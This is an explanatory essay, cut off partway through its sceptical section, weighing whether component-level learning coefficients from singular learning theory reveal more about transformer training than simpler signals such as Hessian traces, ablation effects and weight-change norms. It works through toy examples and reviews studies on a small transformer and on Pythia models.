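# Whether component-level learning coefficients add information beyond simpler training signals

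## Component learning coefficients and the simpler signals they compete with

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, or weights, over many thousands of training steps. Developers usually save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. A researcher who wants to know how a language model learned some ability, such as closing brackets correctly, can compare checkpoints to find which part of the network changed and when. Reading the weights directly is impractical because even a small language model has millions of them. The researcher instead needs a number that can be computed for each part at each checkpoint and that changes when something important happens in that part.

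The component learning coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain the weights of one part of a network. It is high when almost any small change to those weights makes the predictions worse, and low when many changes make no difference. It has a good deal of mathematical theory behind it and takes some effort to estimate. Simpler quantities also shift when a network changes, such as how far the weights have moved or how much worse the network performs when a part is switched off. Researchers disagree about whether the coefficient adds anything to these.

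Much of the argument is based on two studies. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced the component-level learning coefficient and applied it to a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and usually an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Here, a component means the weights of one head or one MLP block. Wang and colleagues' network had two layers of eight heads each, no MLP blocks and about 3 million parameters. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied the same question in Pythia-1B, a public model with 144 components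 and 154 released checkpoints.

### The coefficient as a rate of shrinking

The idea comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted Watanabe's central quantity, the learning coefficient, to the neighbourhood of a single trained network.

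Suppose training has arrived at weights w*, a local minimum of the loss L. (For a language model the loss is the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better.) Pick a small tolerance ε and gather every nearby setting of the weights whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. These settings fill a region of volume V(ε). Tighten the tolerance and the region shrinks. The local learning coefficient, λ, is the exponent that says how fast:

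V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1), as ε goes to 0.

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits of description needed to halve the tolerance once it is already small.

A network with a single weight u, trained to the value u = 0, makes this concrete.

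- If the loss is u², it stays below ε as long as u lies within √ε of zero. The permitted interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is u⁴, the permitted interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With ε at 0.0001, u may wander 0.1 from zero, against 0.01 in the case of u².
- If the network does not use the weight at all, every value of u is fine, the interval never shrinks, and λ = 0.

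The standard description of a minimum is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. With one weight, the Hessian is a single number. At u = 0 it is 2 for the loss u² and 0 for both u⁴ and the unused weight. The Hessian therefore can't distinguish the last two cases, even though a weight under u⁴ affects the predictions once it moves far enough. The exponent does distinguish them, and much of the theoretical case for learning coefficients rests on this, though the example doesn't show how much such directions matter in a real trained network.

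The exponent λ also leaves out some information about curvature. When u² becomes 100u², the second derivative rises from 2 to 200, but λ stays at 1/2. A component's learning coefficient therefore doesn't change when its weights come to matter a hundred times more along a direction that already mattered.

With many weights, the contributions to λ add up as long as the directions do not interact. A loss that rises quadratically in all d directions has λ = d/2, the value for the well-behaved models of classical statistics. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of dimensions. Simple counting works in the toy network that Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) study in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, where one solution pins down three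 more parameters than another and its coefficient is 3/2 higher (8.5 against 7). Interactions lower the total. For the loss (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so the low-loss region is a long strip and the two weights together have λ = 1/2. Lau and colleagues give a more extreme example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/4 and a Hessian at the origin that is all zeros.

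Cullen and colleagues also stress that the exponent, unlike curvature, stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. For example, if the weight u is measured in different units, with u = 10t, the network is the same and the exponent is still 1/2, but u² becomes 100t² and the second derivative grows a hundredfold. A curvature value therefore means little unless the units are fixed.

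λ also affects which solutions Bayesian learning favors. With n samples, a low-loss region of parameter space has a free energy of approximately nL(w*) + λ log n, and regions with lower free energy have higher posterior probability. If two solutions have equal loss, the posterior increasingly favors the one with the lower λ as n grows. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, point out that extending this result to ordinary gradient training remains a hypothesis, supported by some evidence but not proved.

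### One component, or one kind of data

So far, λ describes a whole network on its training data. Wang and colleagues narrow it in two ways. For the component learning coefficient, which they call the weight-refined coefficient, they freeze every weight outside the component at its trained value and let only the component's weights vary. V(ε) is a volume in that smaller space, and the rest of the definition is unchanged. For the data-refined coefficient, they compute the loss on a different dataset, for example computer code instead of the general training text.

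The two restrictions can be used together. An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Because code often repeats variable names and syntax, Wang and colleagues reasoned that an induction head should have a higher coefficient on code than on the training text, and that a head devoted to phrases uncommon in code should have a lower one. Wang and Murfet, who freeze the surrounding weights in the same way, describe a head's coefficient as the slack it has in the current solution.

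Component learning coefficients need not sum to the coefficient of the whole, because each is measured with the rest of the network frozen. For example, if one head contains the parameter u, another contains v, and the loss is (u + v)², each head alone has a coefficient of 1/2 because the frozen head cannot compensate for changes in the other. The pair together also has a coefficient of 1/2, while the separate coefficients sum to 1.

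The other consequence is that a component's coefficient can change while its own weights stay fixed. Let the loss be (au)², where a belongs to a different component from u. While a = 0, the weight u has no effect and its component's coefficient is 0. If training moves a to 1, that coefficient jumps to 1/2, although u has not moved. Whether u's component changed therefore depends on whether "changed" means that the network came to depend on it, which the coefficient measures, or that its weights moved, which the distance they travelled measures.

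### Estimating it by shaking the weights

Nobody can measure a volume in a million dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient from the way the loss responds to random displacements:

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L(w)] − L(w*)).

Here E[L(w)] is the average loss over many settings w drawn at random near w*. If shaking the weights hardly raises the loss, the estimate is small. The draws follow a probability distribution with density proportional to

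exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

Here n is the number of data samples. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss. Raising β makes high-loss draws rarer and so reduces the average rise in loss, which the factor nβ in front of the estimate compensates for. The localisation strength γ keeps draws near the checkpoint by penalising them in proportion to their squared distance from it.

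If we ignore the tether, the formula gives the right answers for the one-weight networks. With loss u², the draws follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. With loss u⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4. Changing an unused weight doesn't change the loss, so its estimate is 0.

In theory β should equal 1/log n. Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30, which makes their estimate thirty times the average rise in loss. For any dataset above a couple of hundred samples, this gives a hotter, more spread-out distribution than the theory prescribes. They set γ to 200. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the choice of γ as a compromise that gives the draws enough room to cover the minimum under study but not enough to reach neighbouring minima. A very large γ keeps the draws so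 close to w* that the estimate falls towards zero regardless of the network's behaviour. The penalty that γ scales also depends on distance in the raw weights, so the estimate is less independent of units than the exact λ.

To produce the draws, researchers normally use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. It runs as follows.

1. Start at the checkpoint w*.
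2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data and step downhill, with the step scaled by nβ.
3. Add a pull back towards w*, proportional to γ and to the distance travelled.
4. Add random Gaussian noise, and record the loss at the new position.
5. Repeat many times, average the recorded losses, subtract L(w*) and multiply by nβ.

In symbols, with step size η, each move is

Δw = (η/2)·[−nβ·∇L(w) + γ·(w* − w)] + noise of variance η.

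For a component coefficient, the researcher discards the part of each move that falls outside the component's weights. One draw takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step. Wang and colleagues took 200 draws in each of four independent runs, so each estimate for one head at one checkpoint used 800 draws. Researchers disagree about how reliable such estimates are and how much computation a long series of them requires.

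The derivation assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of training generally is not one. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the checkpoint's predictions to those of the model with perturbed weights. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative elsewhere, so every checkpoint is a minimum by construction. With this loss, the coefficient instead describes how sensitive the model's current predictions are to changes in its weights, whether or not those predictions are correct.

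### The simpler signals

The simpler signals differ greatly in what they require. In the table below, θ is the component's weights, L is the loss, and K is the divergence that Ji and colleagues use.

| Signal | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-change norm | ‖θ(later) − θ(earlier)‖ | Two checkpoints, no data |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ | A singular value decomposition, no data |
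| Gradient norm | ‖∇L‖ over the component's weights | One gradient |
| Hessian trace | Σ ∂²L/∂θᵢ² | Hessian-vector products |
| Fisher trace | Σ ∂²K/∂θᵢ² | Hessian-vector products |
| Targeted loss | L on chosen data | A forward pass |
| Ablation effect | L(component removed) − L(intact) | Two forward passes |
| Gain Fisher | ∂²K/∂g² at g = 0, output scaled by 1 + g | A few forward passes |

The weight-change norm is the square root of the summed squared differences in weights between two checkpoints. It is easy to compute correctly, but it counts all movement equally, whether or not the movement affects the model's predictions. For example, if the loss is (u + v)², training could raise u and lower v by the same large amount, producing a large norm without changing any prediction.

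Effective rank is a smoothed count of the directions a weight matrix uses. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into independent directions, each with a strength σᵢ, and the formula computes the count from these strengths. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2; if one of them holds 90% of the total, the effective rank is about 1.4. An attention head has several weight matrices, so the researcher must choose one, or a product of two. A random matrix already has a high effective rank before training, so either a rise or a fall during training may be interesting. Effective rank is a different quantity from the rank of the Hessian, which counts directions in which the loss curves.

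The gradient norm is the length of the vector the optimiser uses to update the component's weights. It is zero at an exact minimum whatever the shape of the loss, so it cannot distinguish u² from u⁴ or from an unused weight there. Away from a minimum, it combines persistent pressure on the weights with temporary fluctuations, which can be a large part of the total. In a modular arithmetic experiment in *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), around 85% of each epoch's cumulative gradient norm depended on the order of the examples, under random shuffling as much as under fixed orders. LeDoux argues that under shuffling these contributions largely cancel over many steps. This was one small task, and the share could be quite different in a language model.

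The Hessian trace is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each of the component's weights. Writing out the full Hessian is impossible for a large component, but Hutchinson's estimator can estimate the trace without it. The estimator draws a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1, computes the product Hv, and then takes vᵀHv. Standard software computes Hv in a small multiple of the time a gradient takes. Because the squared entries of v are all 1, the diagonal terms sum to the trace in every draw, while the off-diagonal terms average out toward zero over many draws. For example, if the loss is (a + b)², where a and b are weights, all four entries of the Hessian are 2. The vector (1, 1) gives 8 and (1, −1) gives 0, so the average is 4, the trace.

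Wang and colleagues used 100 data samples and 50 random vectors to estimate each Hessian trace, and reported that this took about as much compute as estimating a learning coefficient. The advantage of the trace is therefore mainly that it is easier to use. These two settings hardly affected the result beyond noise, whereas the sampler for the learning coefficient needed careful tuning.

The Fisher trace is the same sum with the divergence K in place of the loss, so it measures how fast the predictions change and is never negative. It equals the Hessian trace when the data follow the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore run Hutchinson's estimator on text generated by the model, but only for the whole network. Ji and colleagues keep the inputs fixed and compute the trace for every component. Because a trace depends on units, they measure each weight matrix in multiples of its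 typical weight size at the final checkpoint.

Half the rank of the Hessian is a lower bound on the learning coefficient, as Wang and colleagues note. The bound is exact for the loss u², but for u⁴ it gives 0 when the learning coefficient is 1/4. On a real network, the rank depends on the threshold below which a curvature counts as zero, and there is often no obvious place in the spectrum of curvatures to set it. Ji and colleagues use the sampling temperature and radius to set the threshold. Half the number of directions above it, the constrained-direction count, is the part of a learning-coefficient estimate that curvature alone accounts for.

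Targeted loss is a model's loss on data chosen to exercise one skill, tracked across checkpoints. It measures performance without examining the weights. One well-known example is the in-context learning score, the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th, which falls as a model gets better at using earlier text. Such a curve can show quite precisely when a skill appears, but on its own it does not identify the component responsible.

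Ablation tests a specific component. The researcher removes the component's output and records the damage, either as extra loss or, in Ji and colleagues' work, as the divergence from the intact model's predictions. The missing output is replaced with zero, its average over many inputs, or the component's output on an unrelated input, and the results can depend on this choice. They can also mislead when several components perform the same function, because the others compensate for the missing one. Wang and colleagues suggest viewing the learning coefficient itself as a kind of ablation that slightly disturbs weights instead of removing activations.

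The gain Fisher falls between the two. It measures the curvature of the divergence at g = 0 as we scale the component's output by 1 + g. This amounts to a very small ablation that doesn't require choosing a replacement value.

### What would count as adding information

The claim that component coefficients add information can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

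The most modest claim is detection, meaning that the coefficient moves during some stretch of training when every simpler signal stays flat. Dating is a stronger claim, that the coefficient places the change at the right step, or more precisely than simpler signals do. A signal can detect a change reliably and still date it badly, for instance by rising slowly over a period ten times longer than the event. Assignment means attributing the change to the right component. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers detecting transitions and attributing them to components under separate headings. This separation is sensible because a component's coefficient may jump due to events elsewhere in the network, as the example of (au)² shows.

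Prediction is the most demanding test. To pass it, the coefficient must improve predictions of what a component does, or how much the model relies on it, when the simpler signals are already known. The coefficient could track a component's importance closely and still fail if the Fisher trace tracked it just as closely.

Partial rank correlation is a way to run the test. An ordinary rank correlation replaces the values of two quantities by their ranks, from lowest to highest, and reports on a scale from −1 to 1 how well the two orders agree. Ranks are useful here because a learning coefficient and an ablation effect have no common unit and need not be related by a straight line. The partial version first predicts the ranks of both quantities from a third one, the covariate, and then correlates what the predictions missed. With a single covariate z the result is

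r(x,y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a head's coefficient and its ablation effect have a rank correlation of 0.8 across checkpoints, and that each has a correlation of 0.9 with the Fisher trace. The partial correlation controlling for the Fisher trace is then about −0.05, so the coefficient adds almost no information about the ablation effect beyond what the Fisher trace provides. If each had a correlation of only 0.5 with the Fisher trace, the partial correlation would be 0.73, and the coefficient would add useful information.

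Nearly everything in a network drifts during training, so two curves can correlate even if they are unrelated. Ji and colleagues therefore control for the model's overall loss, the scale of the weights and the training step. They correlate both the levels of the signals and their changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Correlated changes come closer to establishing timing, because they show that two signals jump at the same moments, not just that they are high in the same periods. The agreement may still reflect the whole model rather than the component, so as a control they compare each component's geometry with the ablation curves of other components.

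A partial correlation can show that the learning coefficient adds information only beyond the covariates it controls for. If it controls for the training step and the loss but not the Fisher trace, it does not show that the coefficient adds anything to the Fisher trace. If the simpler signal is measured with noise, controlling for it removes only part of the information it carries, and the analysis attributes the rest to the coefficient. Noise in the coefficient has the opposite effect, making it appear to add less than it does.

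Ji and colleagues correlate their geometric measures with the effect of ablation. Wang and colleagues classify most of their heads by the tokens whose prediction suffers most when they ablate the head. Both studies thus use ablation for much of their ground truth, and a learning coefficient judged against ablation can at best match it. Showing that it improves on ablation requires independent knowledge of what the component does, such as its attention pattern or a task whose algorithm the researchers know in advance.

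## The case that component learning coefficients reveal what other signals miss

Wang and colleagues argue that a component's learning coefficient measures how much information about the data the component holds, and that signals requiring less compute track this quantity only some of the time. They support this with theory and a close study of their two-layer transformer. Most of them are at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI.

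### Coefficients as amounts of information

The information reading comes from an equivalent way of writing the exponent, in terms of what happens when we halve the tolerance ε:

λ = −log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to 0.

If a head has a learning coefficient of 20, then halving a small loss tolerance leaves only about one in 2²⁰, or one in a million, of the weight settings that met it before. Specifying one of the remaining settings therefore takes about 20 more bits. A head that stores many unrelated phrases should need more bits than a head that applies one short rule, so its coefficient should be higher.

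Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give this reading a firmer basis with a theorem about whole models. Imagine a sender who transmits n data samples in two parts, first a setting of the model's weights and then the data, encoded using that model's predictions. A precise setting takes many bits to transmit, while a vague one makes the encoded data longer. The best compromise is a tolerance of about 1/n. The cost of naming a region of parameter space grows as the region shrinks, and V(1/n) shrinks like n^(−λ). Compared with a code that uses the true distribution of the data, the message is therefore longer by

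R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The theorem assumes that the samples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. In this formula the exponent multiplies log n, while curvature affects only the bounded term. This is what Urdshals and colleagues mean when they say that degeneracy, the freedom to change weights without changing predictions, matters more than curvature.

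How much the exponent matters relative to curvature depends on the number of samples, n. In a network with a single weight u and a loss tolerance of 1/n, changing the loss from u⁴ to u² shrinks the permitted interval by a factor of n^(1/4), and changing it from u² to 100u² shrinks the interval by a factor of 10. With 10,000 samples the two factors are equal, and each change adds 3.3 bits to the description length. With a billion samples, the change of exponent adds about 7.5 bits and the change of curvature still adds 3.3. The exponent dominates as n grows, but curvature can account for a large part of the description length even with a great deal of data.

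Wang and colleagues also have other reasons to prefer the coefficient. Besides registering directions such as u⁴, which the Hessian misses, it averages over many nearby points. A Hessian trace uses second derivatives at a single point, where small-scale roughness in the measured loss can distort them. The exact coefficient also doesn't depend on the units of the weights, so it is easier to compare across heads whose weights differ in scale. These are good reasons to expect the two quantities to differ, but the difference could be small in a trained transformer, where the directions beyond second order might contribute very little.

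### Sorting sixteen heads by their curves

The transformer in the study has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, reads passages of up to 1,024 tokens, and was trained for about 50,000 steps on the Pile, a large collection of text. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), an earlier study of the same model, used the learning coefficient of the whole network to divide training into five stages. The model first learns bigrams, or common pairs of tokens, and then multigrams, which are longer common sequences, sometimes with gaps. It develops heads that attend to the previous token in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, and it converges in the fifth.

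To test whether component coefficients reflect what heads do, Wang and colleagues first labeled the heads without using the coefficients. They identified some heads from their attention patterns. They also ablated each head, replacing its output with the average over the dataset, and used 100,000 training samples to find the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program compared each of these tokens with templates for repeated sequences, paired brackets and similar constructions, phrases with gaps, and ordinary contiguous phrases. The researchers then inspected examples by hand. In the table below, 1:6 means head 6 of layer 1, counting both from zero.

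| Type | What the heads do | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Attend to the token just before | 0:1, 0:4 | none |
| Current-token | Attend to the current token | 0:5 | none |
| Induction | Continue a repeated sequence | none | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram | Predict memorised phrases and paired brackets | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | 1:0 to 1:5 |

Some labels are better supported than others. For head 1:5, closing brackets, quotation marks and similar patterns explain 98% of the affected tokens. Head 0:7 has the same bracket-matching label, but the automatic procedure recognised only 23% of its affected tokens, and the remaining evidence comes from reading examples.

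Wang and colleagues then used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group the heads by their coefficients. For each head, they plotted the coefficient at successive checkpoints, on the Pile and on code from GitHub, and joined the two curves end to end. K-means places a chosen number of centres among these joined curves, assigns each curve to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its curves, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

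In layer 1, two clusters separated the induction heads from the six multigram heads. With four clusters, the two bracket-matching heads, 1:3 and 1:5, formed their own cluster. In layer 0, three clusters exactly matched the three types in the table. Wang and colleagues conclude that heads which compute differently also develop differently, and that the coefficient shows this.

The result in layer 1 is unlikely to be luck. A random split of eight heads into two and six would isolate the induction heads one time in 28, and all four clustering methods that Wang and colleagues tried isolated them once allowed three clusters. Layer 0 is less convincing because the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye. They computed three standard scores of cluster quality for two to five clusters, and under K-means the scores were best at two, four and five clusters, not three. With three clusters, two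 of the four methods also grouped the current-token head with the previous-token heads. Wang and colleagues argue that such scores are unreliable with only eight curves per layer, which seems right, but that leaves little independent support for the exact match in layer 0.

A successful clustering does not show that the coefficient was necessary. Hoogland, a co-author and the executive director of Timaeus, conceded this to Filan in the podcast interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, saying he thought heads could be clustered "using a bunch of other techniques".

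On the information reading, heads that have memorised more should have higher coefficients. To test this, Wang and colleagues counted the distinct phrases and bracket patterns among each head's most affected tokens and compared the counts with the coefficients at the end of training. The counts explained 78% of the variance in the coefficients in layer 0 and 81% in layer 1. In layer 1, the heads with low coefficients were those whose behaviour a short rule describes, such as copying a repeated sequence or closing a bracket. Hoogland told Filan of similar findings in small networks, where the whole network's coefficient rose with the number of items or tasks it had to memorise.

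This is good evidence that the coefficient measures information, but much weaker evidence that it is more informative than simpler signals. Each correlation uses at most eight heads, and the phrase counts themselves come from ablation. Wang and colleagues also say that the final ablation effects and final Hessian traces rank the heads similarly to the coefficients. If so, those signals would probably correlate with the phrase counts too.

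### Two induction heads on code

At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, have nearly identical coefficients on the Pile. When Wang and colleagues measured coefficients on code, those of the induction heads rose and those of heads that store phrases uncommon in code fell, as they had expected. Head 1:6 also had a significantly higher coefficient on code than 1:7.

From this they predicted that head 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition common in code. To check, they ablated each head and read the passages where the loss rose most. For 1:6, these passages had more punctuation, special characters and structural patterns, while those for 1:7 read more like ordinary prose. The curves on code also show the two heads forming several thousand steps apart.

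This result supports the proponents' case more than any other result on single heads, because the coefficient led the researchers to predict a difference that they then found. However, the baseline it beats is the same coefficient measured on different data. A researcher could instead ablate each induction head and compare how much the loss rises on code and on general text, which takes a few forward passes. Wang and colleagues used a check close to this. If ablation on code separates the heads just as clearly, the useful step was changing the data rather than measuring a learning coefficient.

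The definition is also less reliable on new data because it assumes that the head's weights are at a local minimum of the loss. A network trained on the Pile need not be at a minimum of the loss on code. Small random changes to the weights could then reduce that loss, which would lower the estimate and could even make it negative. A difference between two heads' estimates on code may therefore partly reflect how far each head is from its best weights for code.

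Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-70M, a larger public model. They calculated the relative difference between each head's coefficient on code and on the Pile. In layer 2, the model's only previous-token head stood out from the rest. In layer 3, the heads formed two groups, and the group with the larger relative increase on code contained the induction heads, with one exception (3:2). The researchers confirmed these identities with scores that measure how strongly a head attends to the previous token, or to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. So the method carries over to a larger model, but the attention scores identify the same heads using only forward passes, without any sampling.

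### From falling coefficients to a circuit

The most ambitious claim is about a circuit, a group of components that carry out a computation together. The two-layer transformer behaves much like a one-layer transformer early in training, and the two start to diverge around the third stage. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if heads in different layers learn to work together on longer multigrams, they should start around then, and that this might displace simpler multigrams the heads had already learned.

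To look for the displacement, they measured how much information each head held about simple multigrams. They trained a separate one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the target in place of real text. The loss was the average divergence from the one-layer model's predictions to the two-layer model's. A head's coefficient under this loss is high when small changes to the head make the two-layer model's predictions match the one-layer model's less closely.

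Early in training, these coefficients resembled the ordinary ones. From about the third stage they fell relative to the ordinary ones in all heads, and especially far in one group. That group included the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which was unsurprising because those heads had predicted simple multigrams at step 8,500 and later served other functions. But it also included the layer-0 multigram heads, even though ablation had indicated that they predicted multigrams throughout training. The coefficients of the layer-0 multigram heads began to fall during the third stage, while those of the layer-1 multigram heads were still rising.

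Wang and colleagues proposed that the layer-0 heads were losing some of the simple phrases they had learned and starting to pass information to layer 1. They tested this in several ways.

They first compared the tokens that ablation affected at step 8,500 with those at step 50,000. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By step 50,000, these words were no longer among the tokens most affected by ablating it, and ablating it damaged predictions on the same bracket patterns as ablating head 1:5. The prediction of some phrases also moved between layers. Head 0:0 at first predicted the end of expressions such as "years ago", and head 1:0 later took over.

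The second test was path patching, which isolates the effect that one component has through another. Wang and colleagues ran the network with the layer-0 multigram heads ablated, saved the output of head 1:5, and substituted it into a run of the intact network. Any extra loss must come from what 1:5 no longer receives from those heads. They used artificial sentences with brackets. When a quotation was nested inside parentheses, so that the model had to close the quotation first, the substitution raised the loss, starting at the point in training where they had predicted the change of role. With a simple pair of parentheses, it hurt performance during the fourth stage but had little effect by the end.

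The third test used the weights alone. The K-composition score for an earlier and a later head is

‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖),

where W_OV is the earlier head's matrix for writing information, W_QK is the later head's matrix for deciding where to attend, and the bars denote the size of a matrix. A high score means that the later head can use what the earlier head wrote to choose where to attend. Between multigram heads in the two layers, the scores fell during the second stage and began to rise during the fourth. The scores of all the layer-0 multigram heads turned around together. Wang and colleagues call the resulting arrangement the multigram circuit, and say that to their knowledge it is the first circuit for nested brackets that anyone has found in a transformer trained on natural language.

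In Hoogland's account to Filan, the learning coefficient played a fairly modest part in the discovery, which was to suggest where to look. He described the apparent movement of information between layers as "something that can set you off", and his group still used ablations and composition scores to verify the coordination.

This is evidence that the coefficient is useful, but not that the other tools would have missed the circuit. The proponents can fairly point out that their first reading of the ablations suggested that the layer-0 heads kept the same role, and that the falling coefficients made them look again. But they used ablation for that second look, and the list of affected tokens plainly showed the change in head 0:7. The composition scores would also have been easy to compute first, because there are only 64 pairs of a layer-0 head and a layer-1 head, and the scores need no data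 or sampling. A researcher who plotted all of them over training would have seen the turnaround.

It is harder to say whether that researcher would have thought to plot them or would have understood the turnaround. A fair test would give one team the simpler signals and another team the coefficients, on a model neither has seen, and compare the circuits they find. Wang and colleagues compare how well the coefficient, Hessian measures and ablation each reflect known stages and head types, but not how often each leads to a new discovery.

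### Other training runs and larger models

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer, so they cannot guarantee that their estimates are accurate. They believe the estimates still rank the heads correctly, and most of their results depend only on that ranking. The clustering uses the numerical curves, but a distortion that affected all heads alike would probably leave the groups intact. They also admit that the theory requires a checkpoint to be a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training.

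Wang and colleagues trained three more networks from different random starting points. All four networks developed one current-token head and at least one previous-token head and one induction head, though two networks had only one of each of the last two kinds. To test whether the clusters transferred, the researchers applied groups fitted to the first network to the new ones, using a version of K-means that compares the shapes of curves. In layer 1, the two-group version picked out exactly the induction heads in all three new networks. This is better evidence than the original clustering because the researchers had fixed the groups before applying them. Layer 0 was less consistent. In one network the clustering grouped an extra head with the current-token head, and in another it did not separate the current-token head from multigram heads.

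The new runs also support measuring components rather than whole networks. In some of them the whole-network coefficient never fell, so the third stage did not appear. But the coefficients of the multigram heads began to fall after the second stage in every run. A researcher with only the whole-network value would have missed this decline. A component's Hessian trace or ablation effect might have shown it too.

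In later work on much larger models, Urdshals and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient of whole Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. They compared it with how far they could compress each model without raising its loss by more than a fixed limit. Models with higher coefficients were generally harder to compress. For quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the relation was linear over a large part of training.

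Urdshals and colleagues value compressibility as an independent check because nobody can compare an estimate with the true coefficient at this scale, and the agreement suggests that the estimates respond to something real. But it also supports the sceptic, because quantizing a model and measuring its loss requires no sampler. The tighter the linear relation, the more of the coefficient's information this simpler test already provides. The contributions they list compare the coefficient with compressibility, but don't include a test against a Hessian or Fisher trace or a comparison of individual heads, so the study provides little evidence about component coefficients.

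Susceptibilities do concern components. A susceptibility measures how the average rise in loss from shaking a component's weights would respond if the training data contained slightly more of one token in its context. As Wang and Murfet define it, the susceptibility of component C to a token y after context x is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

Here φ is the rise in loss when only C's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on that token, L is the average loss, and the covariance is over random draws of the weights near the checkpoint. Roughly, a strongly negative value means that changes to C that raise the average loss raise the loss on this token even more. Computing χ for many tokens gives a detailed profile of each head, whereas a data-refined coefficient gives one number for a whole dataset.

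*Structural Inference* (2025) used these profiles to separate known functional groups of heads in a transformer with 3 million parameters, and named sampling quality as its main limitation. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied them to Pythia-14M and grouped tokens with similar profiles into 510 interpretable clusters. Of these, 50.8% matched features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into often interpretable parts. The clusters also remained coherent when the susceptibilities came from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

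Matching the clusters to autoencoder features compares them with an established method, but one that takes a lot of compute. The unmatched half could contain patterns that autoencoders miss, or patterns that this particular set of features didn't include. In either case, the clusters show which kinds of text a model treats alike, but not when an attention head changed during training.

Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities to intervene in training. Baker and colleagues had already found, in *Structural Inference*, a direction in the susceptibilities of their 3-million-parameter model that links repeated sequences in the data to the heads of the induction circuit. When Wang and Murfet gave the corresponding tokens more weight in training, the circuit formed earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that susceptibilities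 pick out something training depends on. But most of these tokens complete repeated sequences, so a simple text search could find them. Showing that the theory adds something here would require weights based on susceptibilities to outperform weights based on that search.

Ji and colleagues review applications of learning coefficient estimates and the related susceptibility methods to Pythia models and a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They report that none had separated the estimate from Fisher information, a baseline that takes little compute, or had an independently identified mechanism to test it against.

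## The case that the extra theory buys little

The sceptics' case starts from that missing baseline. They only need to show that the learning coefficient adds little for someone who already has the curvature, the weights and the ablation effects, even if it is correct and useful on its own.

### Curvature under another name

In theory, the coefficient differs from curvature in two ways. It doesn't depend on how steep a quadratic direction is, and it does depend on directions that have no curvature, such as those where the loss grows as u⁴. The estimates researchers compute may have neither property, because the penalty γ keeps the draws close to the checkpoint.

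We can check this on networks with one weight. If the loss is quadratic with second derivative h, the draws have variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the estimate is

λ̂ = ½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

The table applies Wang and colleagues' settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, to four losses. The quartic losses have no such simple formula, but their values follow from the same definition of the estimate.

| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Exact coefficient | Estimate |
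|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 2 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 100u² | 200 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| u⁴ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 10,000u⁴ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

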